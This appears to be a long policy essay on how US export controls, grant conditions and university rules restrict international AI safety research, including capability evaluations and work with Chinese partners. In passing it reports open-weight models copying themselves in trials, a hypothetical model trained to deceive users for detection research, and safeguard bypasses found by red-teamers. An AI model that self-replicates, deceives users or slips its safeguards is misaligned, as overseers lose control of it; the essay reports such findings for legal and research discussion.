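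Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models off for everyone. The government allowed a small group of vetted users back onto Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments.

The order is worrying for safety researchers because a report of a safety flaw seems to have prompted it. Hoefer (2026) writes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the government acted after another company reported bypassing Mythos's safeguards. At least one security researcher who saw that work called it defensive research. Other reporting, from a single source, pointed to fears that a group linked to China had gained access. The government never published its letter, so its reasons remain uncertain.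 But if reporting a safety flaw can lead to a worldwide shutdown within days, researchers and companies have a reason to hesitate before reporting one.

Hoefer distinguishes a narrow test, which would restrict a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already do with other tools, from a broad test, which would restrict any model that has a sensitive capability. Anthropic's defence that other models could do the same things works only under the narrow test. The broad test is easier to administer and lets officials act before a capability spreads, but nearly every frontier model would fail it. The narrow test seems better for joint safety research, since partners could at least predict that a model no more dangerous than its open-weight rivals would stay available. BIS has not committed to either test, and HSF Kramer expects that the agency may keep using company-specific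 letters when developers release new models.

### Three kinds of privileged access

To test whether a model is withholding information, for instance, researchers may need its weights, or readings of its internal activity as it runs. An American developer that gave the weights to a researcher in Beijing would be exporting them. With 4E091 gone, that export may not need a licence if the researcher's university is unlisted, but few companies would hand over their most valuable asset on that basis. The developer could instead keep the weights at home, run the researcher's experiments and send back the results. This is safer, though detailed readings from an unpublished model could count as controlled technology if they revealed how to build something on the control list.

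Sending a fine-tuned model abroad for testing is easier if the original was open-weight. Suppose the Californian group trains an open model to deceive its users so that a partner in Beijing can test methods of detecting the deception. If the group publishes the altered weights, they are outside the EAR. If it withholds them because it considers them dangerous, the fundamental research exclusion may not cover them, but the group could probably still send them to an unlisted university as an EAR99 item. It would need a licence to send them to a listed institute.

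Whether export controls cover time on a shared cluster depends on where the chips are. If they stay in California, nobody exports them, so the November rule does not appear to apply and BIS's older view of remote computing probably still holds. If they are in Singapore, the limit matters. Few safety experiments need anything like 760 H100s, but a small project could run into trouble if the data centre's other Chinese customers have used most of the allowance. BIS refers to "companies" in some passages and "an entity" in others, so a cautious lawyer would assume that the rule covers Chinese universities. Universities can ask BIS about this until 19 January 2027, when public comment on the rule closes.

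### Who exports an answer?

A model can also disclose controlled information in its answers. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the law already covers this, because both the ITAR and the EAR define controlled information by its content, not by who or what produced it. It describes tests by the Law Reform Institute on publicly available models from four leading American developers. Plain questions were enough to get every model to produce information about at least one category of military item that would probably be subject to the ITAR. An expert on those regulations helped judge the answers, but nobody built the items to check whether the instructions were correct.

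It is less clear who the exporter is when a user in China asks the question. The EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item. The user is the recipient, so Just Security concludes that the exporter is the company that runs the model and gives people access to it. On this reading, the company could be liable even if the user tricked the model, because civil penalties under export law do not depend on intent. The company could not simply argue that the model had learned everything from public sources, because a model may combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and answering one person does not count as publishing.

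This reading of the law is plausible and has some support in BIS's older opinions on software. According to Wiley, BIS accepted that letting foreigners use a program on an American server was not an export, provided that they did not receive controlled technology. A detailed answer about a controlled item could contain such technology. But the reading would be very hard to follow, because a company would have to classify each answer as the model wrote it, without reliable knowledge of the user's nationality or location. An expert may need hours to classify a single document. Just Security reports that neither BIS nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance.

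Safety researchers are more exposed to this problem than ordinary users, because they often work with models that have weak safeguards or none. Foreign staff who test an unreleased model at an AI company might receive controlled information, which would be a deemed export. Just Security recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence firms already use, that include staff screening and logs of what people ask the model. The article does not cover open-weight models, but the same reasoning would suggest that a university running a modified open model on its own server for a partner in Beijing was the exporter.

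### Are chip controls a safety measure?

BIS defended the Diffusion rule partly on safety grounds. It argued that slowing the spread of weights and large clusters would leave time for "the development of safety mitigations" before the most advanced systems reached the rest of the world. It had in mind a delay of about 12 months, or one generation, and set the quotas for approved data-centre companies outside the partner countries so that their clusters would be that far behind the largest.

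There is a reasonable case for treating export controls on chips as safety policy. Chips are physical objects that few factories can make, so governments can restrict them more easily than ideas or software. If fewer developers can train the most powerful models, fewer can make a catastrophic mistake, and a leader with a comfortable margin can spend longer on testing. People who share Dario Amodei's fear of a Chinese lead have another reason to take this view.

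Delaying AI development through export controls makes AI safer only if developers use the time to work on safety and the results reach everyone who needs them. Chip controls don't make Chinese companies' existing models safer, and a company short of chips may save them for catching up and cut back on testing. BIS also saw safety benefits in access, and left open-weight models uncontrolled partly so that independent researchers and governments could study their risks. Whether the controls help depends on how dangerous the models are. Wide access is useful while outsiders can find flaws faster than criminals can exploit them, but it becomes a liability once a single stolen copy could do irreversible harm.

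Calling export controls a safety measure could make cooperation harder. Chinese officials may then suspect that other safety proposals are also meant to hold back Chinese companies. They would be most suspicious of proposals to count chips or inspect data centres, because the United States could use the same information to enforce its export controls.

There is little evidence on this. The parties reached the September 2026 agreement on AI incidents while chip controls were in force, but according to Stanciuc the controls were not part of the talks. So the controls do not rule out cooperation, at least when the two subjects are kept separate. The reasons BIS gives for the November rule mostly concern military and intelligence threats, such as better weapons and cyber-espionage. This describes the purpose of chip controls more accurately than presenting them as a benefit to both sides, and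 it probably does less damage to safety talks.

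## May evaluators discuss dangerous capabilities across borders?

Export controls affect AI safety research most directly when evaluators test whether a model could help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. An American evaluator can probably tell a foreign colleague how well the model scored, because nobody can learn how to make a weapon from a score. But the evaluator may need the government's permission to share the questions, the correct answers or the reasons for a mark, even if the colleague is British or Canadian and works in the same office.

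### What goes into a test

A company that wants to know whether its model could help a terrorist needs experts in the relevant subject. They write questions about the points where an amateur would get stuck, prepare reference answers because a fluent reply can be wrong, and judge which parts of the model's replies would work. The questions reveal what experts consider important, and the reference answers supply the knowledge an amateur lacks. The graded replies may be the most sensitive material, because they separate the model's sound advice from its mistakes.

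*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025), an article on the legal website Lawfare, describes how such testing works for biology. Evaluators ask the model short questions, hold long conversations with it and set it multi-step tasks. Some tests use harmless organisms as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Evaluators also record how easily a user could get round the model's safeguards. Companies bring in consulting firms and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, so many people handle the material.

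Test designers can keep some hazardous knowledge out of a public test. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) is a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security. Its makers removed sensitive and export-controlled information, left out questions that experts judged especially hazardous, and had a lawyer advise them on the ITAR. The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind, according to the Center for AI Safety's page *The WMDP Benchmark*.

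Researchers anywhere can discuss a test like this, but it measures the danger indirectly. A high score shows that a model knows the field, but not whether it could guide a person through a real project. To find that out, evaluators need a more realistic test, which is harder to share.

### How the rules reach biological knowledge

Under the EAR, "technology" includes unpublished information on how to produce certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. The ITAR cover biological agents designed or modified for military use and the related technical data. Both an evaluator's notes and a model's answers can fall under either set of rules.

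Bloomfield and colleagues point out that, under the deemed-export rule, an American tester in Washington may need permission to send results to a British colleague in Palo Alto. One evaluation could require several authorisations, from two agencies with different criteria, for people of different nationalities. Fixing the problems it reveals could require more authorisations, because the engineers who improve the safeguards may need to see the same material.

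Evaluators can discuss some dangerous capabilities across borders because export controls have exclusions for public information. For example, they can freely discuss a question drawn from a journal article, along with the article's answer. A company's confidential test results generally don't qualify for these exclusions.

Another rule applies to American evaluators' own conduct anywhere in the world, even if they share nothing. The EAR forbid "US persons" from providing any service that they know "may assist or benefit" the design, development or production of biological weapons. A tester who gets a model to describe such work might wonder whether that counts as such a service. Bloomfield and colleagues think it should not, and they are surely right, since a tester who records the answer securely and reports the flaw has helped nobody build a weapon. But BIS has not explicitly said so,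 and breaking the rule can lead to prison.

Time is the main practical difficulty. According to the article, an authorisation can take a month or more, while competition pushes AI companies to finish their evaluations within weeks. A company can delay its release, exclude foreign experts from the test or take the legal risk, and it might also test less.

The article argues more convincingly that the law covers this work than that the law has damaged it. It cites no evaluation that a licence requirement delayed or stopped. Its main evidence of practical harm is a letter to the White House in which Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". OpenAI has an interest in lighter regulation, and Lehane also asks for relief from many other rules, but a company has little reason to invent a legal problem with its own safety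 tests.

### Why allies need permission too

Many of the best biosecurity experts are citizens of countries friendly to the United States. Bloomfield and colleagues point to a paper in *Science* by researchers at institutions in the United States, Switzerland and Britain. It exposed weaknesses in the screening of synthetic DNA orders and helped to fix them.

The EAR allow certain biological technology to be shared without a licence with members of the Australia Group, 43 participants that coordinate their controls on chemical and biological materials. China is not a member. A licence exception also lets evaluators share some controlled technology, for official, non-commercial use, with foreign government agencies that work with the United States or an allied government on biodefence. The exception could help a government testing institute but not a private evaluator in London.

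The ITAR are much more restrictive. Their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia do not cover controlled information about biological agents. Both agencies can authorize repeated exchanges with named people over several years, which would suit a stable team better than an expert whom a company calls in for a week.

An evaluator may also not know beforehand which rules a conversation will fall under, because the model's answers are hard to predict. Suppose an American and a British specialist are testing a model together. They begin with questions about a dual-use pathogen, which they may discuss without a licence. If the model starts to describe a military modification, the British specialist may be reading ITAR technical data.

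*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that the US government test advanced AI tools for biological design with support from the international network of AI safety institutes. Officials who followed this advice would have to decide what American testers could share with the other institutes.

### The separate law on nuclear information

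Evaluations of nuclear capabilities come under a stricter statute. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data the government has declassified or removed from the category. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because the restrictions apply even if no official has classified it.

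In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Its author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from unclassified sources and interviews. A judge temporarily blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. The courts never finally decided how far the law applies to private work. Much the same question arises when an AI model assembles public facts into a weapon design.

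An evaluator with the right clearance could judge whether a model's account of a nuclear weapon was correct. But telling an uncleared colleague which answer was right might disclose Restricted Data, even if the colleague were American. Britain receives some American weapons data under a 1958 agreement, through government channels that a company or university can't use on its own authority.

Civil nuclear technology has its own rules, in Part 810 of the Energy Department's regulations. They cover assistance to foreign nuclear programmes, including technology transfers to foreigners inside the United States. Assistance to many friendly countries has general permission, but assistance to China needs specific authorisation. Published information and the results of fundamental research are exempt.

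### Does withholding a hazard make it harder to share?

Responsible evaluators often leave dangerous details out of their papers. The EAR exclusions depend on publication, so evaluators who withhold these details appear to lose legal protection that less careful colleagues would keep by publishing them.

Suppose a university group in California tests several models for biological risk. It publishes its method and scores but puts the reference answers in an annex that it will never release. The published paper is not subject to the EAR, but the annex is, because the group chose to restrict it. The note to section 734.8 on such decisions, on the Bureau of Industry and Security's website, does not make this depend on the group's motive.

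The rule that lets authors send drafts abroad would not cover the annex, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) protects only material that the sender intends to make public. Under another note to section 734.8, researchers may voluntarily submit work to the US government for review before publication, and whatever they then release in line with that review counts as intended for publication. This would protect the redacted paper, but it would not let the group send the deleted parts to Toronto or Beijing.

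The legal text supports the paradox, with limits. Only the withheld details of a project come under the EAR, and not all of them need a licence, since many would be EAR99 items. Biology is the hard case because the details a careful evaluator withholds are also the most likely to match an entry on the control list.

Publication is a less reliable way to exempt information from the ITAR. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain* section, releasing information to the general public, which would include posting it online, puts it in the public domain only if the responsible government agency has first approved the release. The University of South Florida warns its staff that even the unpublished results of fundamental research may fall outside the public domain without such approval. Publishing nuclear weapons data does not remove the restrictions on it.

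| Unpublished information | British colleague | Chinese colleague | Would publishing it lift the control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use biology (EAR) | Often needs no licence | Usually needs a licence | Generally yes |
| Military biology (ITAR) | Needs authorisation | The general policy is to refuse | Only through approved channels |
| Nuclear weapons design (Atomic Energy Act) | Government channels only | Forbidden | No, and publishing it may be a crime |

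Something close to the paradox happened in 2012, after two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. The US government's biosecurity advisory board, the NSABB (2012), at first recommended that the journals remove details that could help someone misuse the work, with the full version going only to people who needed it. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, said officials had told its members that such limited sharing was impossible for legal and security reasons, including export regulations, so the details could go either to everyone or to no one.

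The board then recommended full publication, and NIH, the main US funder of medical research, agreed. NIH stressed that the findings would help countries prepare for a pandemic, but the export rules also contributed to publication by ruling out the cautious middle course. Meanwhile Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch team, told a conference in London that he could not describe his work because his own government's export controls still applied.

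Burns (2012), an American export lawyer, asked whether a few researchers could turn sensitive material into fundamental research by publishing it. He thought the government should protect truly sensitive information through classification rather than export controls. That would remove the paradox, because information stays classified whatever its discoverer plans to do with it. It would also exclude every colleague without a clearance, including Americans.

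### The case for restricting the knowledge whatever the purpose

Some people would accept all these burdens. As Just Security argues about missile designs, the harm comes from the information itself, whether it appears in a leaked document or a chat window. The same is true of an answer key that well-meaning evaluators wrote, because anyone who steals or copies it can use it for another purpose, and nobody can recall it. Officials would also struggle to tell a real evaluation from a pretext, and a weapons programme would benefit from having an expert correct its mistakes.

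A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Using export controls to reduce biorisk*, treats the controls as useful. It notes that they already cover many pathogens, their genetic material and the technology to produce them, and that Congress widened the Commerce Department's powers over emerging technologies in 2018. Even Bloomfield and colleagues see some benefit, because a company that might be liable when its model gives controlled information to foreigners has a reason to test the model thoroughly.

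This is a strong argument against sending reference answers to a laboratory in a rival country. Each side can test its own models with its own experts, so grading the models' answers together offers a modest gain and risks a very large loss. The argument is much weaker against including a trusted specialist from an allied country, who may know more than their American colleagues. Excluding that specialist protects little and could allow a dangerous model to pass the evaluation.

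Nationality is also only a rough guide to who can be trusted. A June 2026 order barred foreigners from two Anthropic models. *The Fable Fiasco*, the R Street Institute's critique of the order, notes that nothing in it stopped an American from using a model and forwarding its answers abroad.

### What the Lawfare authors recommend

Bloomfield and colleagues would keep the controls but allow testing under them. They want BIS and the State Department to issue guidance confirming that genuine biosecurity evaluations serve US national security. In it, the agencies would explain which licences evaluators should use, including multi-year ones, commit to answering applications within a set time, and state that such testing does not break the rule on assisting weapons programmes.

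The paper also proposes a new licence exception under the EAR and a matching exemption under the ITAR, which would let approved organisations work with foreign specialists without applying for a licence for each exchange. The agencies might limit this to people from low-risk countries, require staff screening and security procedures, and audit the organisations' records. Companies usually test for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks at the same time, so the paper recommends that the agencies address those risks too.

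In Lehane's letter, OpenAI asks more broadly for general authorisations for safety work on these risks "and other sensitive domains", or for confirmation that companies need none. The letter refers to "vetted personnel" but does not say who would vet them or which countries they could come from.

The guidance looks easier because it would mostly clarify existing rules. The exceptions would help allied experts more, though they would probably exclude Chinese experts by design. Neither step would permit sharing nuclear weapons data, because BIS and the State Department can't waive the Atomic Energy Act. By December 2026, neither agency appeared to have adopted the proposals.

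### When the government asks

A government can also limit research without using any of these laws. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described new attacks, found with one of the company's models, on two methods of protecting data. The attacks did not affect any system in use, and the company published them for anyone in any country to read.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government about the weaknesses and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods.

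The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, may have wanted more than that. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report based on unnamed sources. The agency reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports that the administration asked for a pause, and adds that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. It is unclear whether every company complied.

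The NSA disputes this account, as Barrett (2026) reported on 8 December in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs to*. The companies' statement mentions no request and announces no pause. The statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The request therefore remains unconfirmed, but the companies did withhold their findings after consulting the government.

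That decision may have changed their legal position. The July attacks are public, so the EAR does not cover them. The later findings are restricted, and the control list has entries for technology that defeats encryption. A researcher at either company might therefore now need a licence to get a Swiss cryptographer's opinion on them.

A private request is harder for researchers to deal with than a licence rule. A university lawyer can look up an entry on the control list, but when the NSA makes a request privately to a company, no published text defines which work it covers, when it ends or how anyone could appeal. A foreign partner might learn of the request only when American colleagues stopped discussing the subject. Secrecy does have a practical advantage, because a public order precise enough for researchers to follow could also show attackers where to look.

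## How do American funders and universities decide who may work with whom?

Export controls don't restrict most openly published research, but a funder can still refuse to pay for it. American agencies attach conditions to their grants, and universities enforce them because they could otherwise lose the money. For years the agencies mostly asked researchers to disclose their foreign ties and then judged the risks of each project. In 2026 they moved towards barring partners by name, whatever the project is about. None of these rules exempts AI safety research.

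### What an applicant has to disclose

Suppose a professor in California wants to test whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) conceal their mistakes. She plans to work with a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, and they intend to publish everything. She applies to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic computer science.

Under NSPM-33, the presidential memorandum of January 2021, a researcher seeking federal funding must disclose every post she holds, at home or abroad and paid or unpaid, and all support for her research, including in-kind help such as a visiting student paid by a foreign university. An institution that receives more than $50 million a year in federal research money must certify that it runs a research-security programme covering cybersecurity, checks on foreign travel and staff training.

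Congress wrote several research-security duties into law in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The Act keeps members of "malign foreign talent recruitment programs" off federally funded projects. In a typical program of this kind, a government pays a researcher to do something improper, such as handing over unpublished work or hiding the arrangement from an employer. The Act also requires applicants to take research-security training and universities to tell NSF about gifts and contracts worth $50,000 or more from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

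Universities must certify some of this when they apply for funding. NSF (2025) told them that they would have to submit new certifications with every proposal from 2 December 2025. NSF's 2026 draft guidance would also add export controls and disclosure duties to the ethics training that researchers already take, according to R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access* (2026).

None of this stops the professor from working with Fudan, but she has to disclose the partnership. In the 2022 Act, Congress specifically protected international projects that involve an open and reciprocal exchange of scientific information, provided no other law controls that information.

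### How the agencies review a project

NSF asks outside scientists to judge a proposal's merit, and its own staff consider the security risks. It has been trying out a procedure for the security review called TRUST (Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency). Staff check whether the researchers hold posts at restricted organisations or take money from them, whether anyone has failed to disclose something, and whether the work has foreseeable uses that could harm national security. NSF began with quantum research and planned to move on to other sensitive technologies, including AI.

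If the reviewers find a problem, the university can offer to reduce the risk, for example by changing who has access to the work. NSF's 2026 draft guidance would use this option more. According to the University of Michigan's *NSF releases request for information* (2026), NSF would give up its power to use credible national security concerns as grounds for returning a proposal without review. Such proposals could go through TRUST instead.

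The Pentagon also funds a great deal of university research. Since 2023 its staff have checked proposals against a matrix with four headings: foreign talent programmes, foreign funding, patents filed in countries of concern, and ties to listed institutions. Under the matrix, staff reject the proposal, demand changes or let it through, depending on how serious and recent the ties are.

The Pentagon's matrix is almost entirely about people and institutions. Under NSF's procedure, reviewers do consider the subject of the research, but only to look for harm. A reviewer might ask whether a foreign army could use the professor's test, but is not required to ask what could go wrong if nobody builds it.

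### NSF's planned ban on listed partners

On 8 July 2026, NSF announced in an open letter to researchers, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, that it plans to ban work with some partners even if researchers take steps to reduce the risk. It plans to introduce the ban in the fiscal year that began on 1 October. Under the ban, researchers named as senior or key personnel on an NSF award may not work with a restricted entity, or anyone it employs, on research that the award pays for. They also may not hold a post at a restricted entity or receive research support from one during the award. The researchers and a university official will have to certify compliance when they apply.

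Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* counts 12 lists in NSF's planned ban. They include the Entity List and the Pentagon's Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies, according to *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

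Science's *New NSF policy would ban almost all collaborations with Chinese scientists* (2026) reports that the lists contain hundreds of leading Chinese universities, laboratories and other bodies. Fudan is almost certainly among them, since NSF says the ban brings it into line with the Pentagon, which has listed Fudan. The magazine describes a ban on collaboration by "every U.S. scientist" NSF funds, but the ban in the letter is narrower. The professor could still write a paper with her Fudan colleague if no NSF money supported it. She could not accept a visiting post at Fudan, even an unpaid one, because that part of the ban applies to her personally rather than to the project.

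The export rules allow researchers to write openly published papers with listed organizations such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, but the new policy would not allow NSF money to pay for such papers.

NSF has not defined "research collaboration". In *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026), the law firm Steptoe warns that the term might include joint publications, visiting scholars and shared data. It adds that a false certification could expose a university to penalties under the False Claims Act, which covers reckless errors as well as deliberate lies. Steptoe advises universities to stop letting professors prepare NSF applications on their own and to have central staff screen every partner. Law firms have an interest in recommending more legal review. A university that follows this advice will probably turn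 down some projects that NSF would have allowed.

The vagueness matters for AI safety because many experiments use Chinese open-weight models. The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of military companies in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military* (2026). Alibaba develops Qwen, a family of open-weight models that safety researchers often study. Downloading published weights is hardly collaboration, but Steptoe notes that NSF's reference to contracts could extend the ban to buying ordinary research tools or services from a listed company. The ban might then cover a group that pays Alibaba to run a model for it.

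The ban was probably not yet in force in early December. NSF tied it to new guidance for all its grants and was taking comments on a second draft of that guidance until 27 November.

### The Pentagon's list of institutions

Under Section 1286 of the 2019 defence authorisation act, the Pentagon keeps a separate list of foreign institutions that it accuses of "problematic activities". The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, published an update on 23 July 2026 that names 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. The department says their conduct makes it more likely that others will misappropriate US government-funded research.

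The update added Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Shandong University. Kharon, which sells sanctions research, describes them as three of China's most prominent civilian research universities. Earlier additions were more often specialist technical institutions. UC Irvine's *Institutions added to the 1286 list* shows that the June 2025 update included the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences and Guilin University of Electronic Technology, although it also included Chongqing University.

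Two of the three newly named universities do notable work on AI safety. In December 2024, a team at Fudan reported that two open-weight models, one of them American, had set up working copies of themselves in at least half of the trials. Researchers disagree about how alarming the result is, but it is directly relevant to whether people could lose control of an AI system. A group at Shanghai Jiao Tong led the development of R-Judge, a public test of whether a model recognises danger in records of what AI agents have done. Shandong University is much less prominent in the field.

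The list may also include Tsinghua University in Beijing, whose researchers built SafetyBench, a public set of more than 11,000 multiple-choice questions on model safety. UCLA's student newspaper names Tsinghua among the listed institutions that UCLA has worked with.

Since the 2026 fiscal year, Congress has barred the Pentagon from funding fundamental research with listed institutions. If the professor took her proposal to the Pentagon instead of NSF, she would have to drop her Fudan partner. According to China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026), the restrictions cover co-authorship and shared equipment as well as grants and contracts. Universities are unsure whether a co-author's former job at a listed institution would trigger them.

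The Department of War also advises American researchers and companies to use "strict caution" when considering any collaboration or data-sharing with a listed institution. The advice isn't binding, and it also covers work that the Pentagon doesn't fund. But in August the Pentagon gave UCLA and 29 other universities a strong reason to treat the advice as a rule when it ordered them to review their foreign partnerships and end the problematic ones, or risk losing eligibility for federal research funding.

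There is a reasonable case for the listings, because China's government encourages civilian universities to help the armed forces, and an open partnership can give a visiting researcher access to people and unpublished ideas as well as results. Denis Simon of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours diplomatic restraint, told the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily that Washington was becoming less willing to distinguish elite civilian universities from those with traditional defence ties. That seems a fair description of the policy, despite the newspaper's ownership. A large university can have one department that works on missiles and another that tests chatbots, and a list of institutions does not distinguish between them.

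### The Wolf Amendment

The model for a broader ban is the Wolf Amendment, a clause in a 2011 spending act. It bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from using their funds to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally" with China or any Chinese-owned company, unless Congress specifically authorises it. Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman who oversaw NASA's budget, wrote the clause because he feared that China would gain from American space technology. Congress has renewed it in later spending acts.

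Spending even a small sum can break the rule. In October 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the science office had violated it by spending about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials.

The word "bilaterally" leaves room for projects with several countries. Later versions also let NASA go ahead with a bilateral activity if it certifies to Congress, after consulting the FBI, that the activity does not risk passing sensitive technology to China and will not involve officials responsible for human rights abuses. NASA used this exception in 2023 so that researchers it funds could apply to study Moon rocks brought back by China's Chang'e-5 mission.

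NASA pays for little research on AI safety, so the amendment has not hindered that research much. The amendment matters more for the science office, which helps set American policy on AI. The office could join a meeting of many governments on AI risk, but it would need a certification before using its own budget for technical talks with China alone.

### The proposal to extend the limit to every federal grant

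On 29 May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending, proposed a similar restriction for all federal awards. Its proposal would rewrite the Uniform Guidance, the common rulebook for grants. According to CRS's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026), 41 other agencies and departments joined the proposal, and OMB's later amendments would apply to all of them automatically.

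A new section, 200.220, drafted by OMB (2026), would forbid anyone who receives federal funds, directly or through another recipient, from spending them on a "bilateral or multilateral collaboration", or any other joint programme, agreement or activity, with a covered foreign country or entity. The ban would apply to research, technical help, travel and indirect costs, which are the shared expenses of buildings, libraries and administration that a university partly charges to its grants.

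A "covered foreign country" is one that a statute, executive order or other federal law designates in any of these ways:

- a foreign adversary
- a country of particular concern
- a country under sanctions or restrictions related to national security, defence or intelligence

A "covered foreign entity" is an organisation that meets at least one of these tests:

- a covered country owns or controls it, or it acts on that country's behalf
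- a federal agency identifies it as an "entity of particular concern" on a list that a statute provides for
- it has ties to the military, intelligence or security services of a covered country

China is a foreign adversary under existing rules, and its government runs the country's public universities, so almost every Chinese university would be covered, whether or not it appears on a list. Some of the other wording is vague. The State Department uses "country of particular concern" for governments that severely violate religious freedom, and in recent years it has applied the term to Saudi Arabia and Pakistan. If OMB is using the term the same way, an American group could not use a federal grant to work with a Saudi state university on AI safety either.

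The law firm Dorsey describes section 200.220 as expanding the Wolf Amendment to all federal awards. The section is also broader in that it covers multilateral work. If ten universities in eight countries built a shared safety test and one of them was Fudan, a researcher with NASA money could probably take part under the Wolf Amendment. But section 200.220 would bar every American member from spending federal money on the project unless an agency made an exception.

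The agency that awarded the money could make an exception for a project that a statute expressly authorises. For any other project, the head of the agency or a designated official would have to find that it serves the national interest and "does not pose a risk to national security". The section includes no procedure for requesting an exception and no deadline for the agency's answer.

A safety project could plausibly meet the national-interest condition, since Americans would benefit from better ways to detect deceptive AI systems. The other condition is harder to meet because, read literally, it requires no risk at all, so an official could not approve a project with a small risk and a much larger benefit. Officials might be more flexible in practice, but they would be taking personal responsibility for any partnership they approved and would face few consequences for refusing.

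OMB argues that Congress has already recognised the danger for some agencies, and that one standard would be more consistent. The consistency argument has some force, because without a common rule a team that one agency turned down could try another, and universities have to learn each funder's conditions separately. But Congress wrote the Wolf Amendment for particular agencies and has renewed it for 15 years without extending it to every grant. That record only weakly supports the view that Congress wants the same limit everywhere. Lawmakers who want a broader limit can legislate, as Senator Banks proposed two weeks earlier in the US Senate's *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), a bill to prohibit certain federally funded collaborations.

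Other parts of the proposal would affect partners in friendly countries. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes a "domestic-first" rule under which research awards would normally go only to American organisations. An agency could include an international element only if it found this justified and in the national interest. It might consider, for instance, whether the foreign partner had expertise unavailable in the United States. British or Canadian safety researchers might qualify, but someone would have to make the case for including them.

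Senior political appointees would also review discretionary awards before agencies issued them, and peer reviewers' recommendations would be advisory. Researchers could use grant money to attend a conference only with the agency's express approval. This would be awkward in AI, where researchers present much of their work at conferences and often meet foreign colleagues there.

### Where the proposal stands

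OMB wanted the rule to take effect on 1 October 2026, but Section 157 of a temporary spending act bars OMB from issuing or finalising it, or a substantially similar rule, through 11 December. Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) reports that President Trump signed the act on 2 September, after the Senate had passed it by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48.

Zhang (2026) explains in *Congress Delays OMB Grantmaking Rule with Stopgap Funding Bill* that the act did not stop OMB from working on the text. It was unclear whether the act prevented other agencies from adopting similar rules. NSF had proposed changes to align its grantmaking with OMB's draft but has since abandoned that plan, according to van Deelen (2026) in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*. FASEB (2026), a federation of biology societies, adds that NSF intends to make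 any such changes only after the government issues final requirements. Other agencies are still writing parts of the proposal into their own policies, according to AIBS, an association of biologists that opposes the rule.

NSF's retreat does not by itself lift its ban on listed partners. The agency announced that ban separately and based it on the Pentagon's practice, not on OMB's draft. A researcher with a partner at Fudan could therefore read that NSF had "walked back" its plans and wrongly conclude that the ban was gone.

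In early December the future of OMB's rule depended on the next spending act. *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, a campaign page, warned that none of the proposed funding bills contained language to block the rule. *The Year-End Pile-Up*, a Stand Up for Science Foundation piece written by an opponent of the rule on 7 December, reported that Senator Susan Collins and some House Democrats supported extending the current block. If the block lapses, OMB can publish a final rule when it is ready, but the rule generally could not take effect until at least 30 days after publication. OMB's director has said the office will not implement it before 1 January.

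In *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say*, published on 7 December, McLean (2026) reported new warnings that the proposal would undercut peer review. The rule would apply to new awards and to amendments made after it took effect, so the professor could win her grant under the present rules and face the restriction when she asked to change or extend the grant.

### Sharing data with "countries of concern"

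A separate set of rules limits the data that researchers may send abroad. The Daily Bruin's *UCLA to limit data sharing with ‘countries of concern’* (2026) reports that two UCLA vice chancellors announced a review process in a campus-wide email on 23 October 2026. The process covers sharing data and biological samples with people or organisations associated with China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The vice chancellors also encouraged researchers to sign contracts before transferring research materials, and to consult the university's export-control office before dealing with countries under US sanctions.

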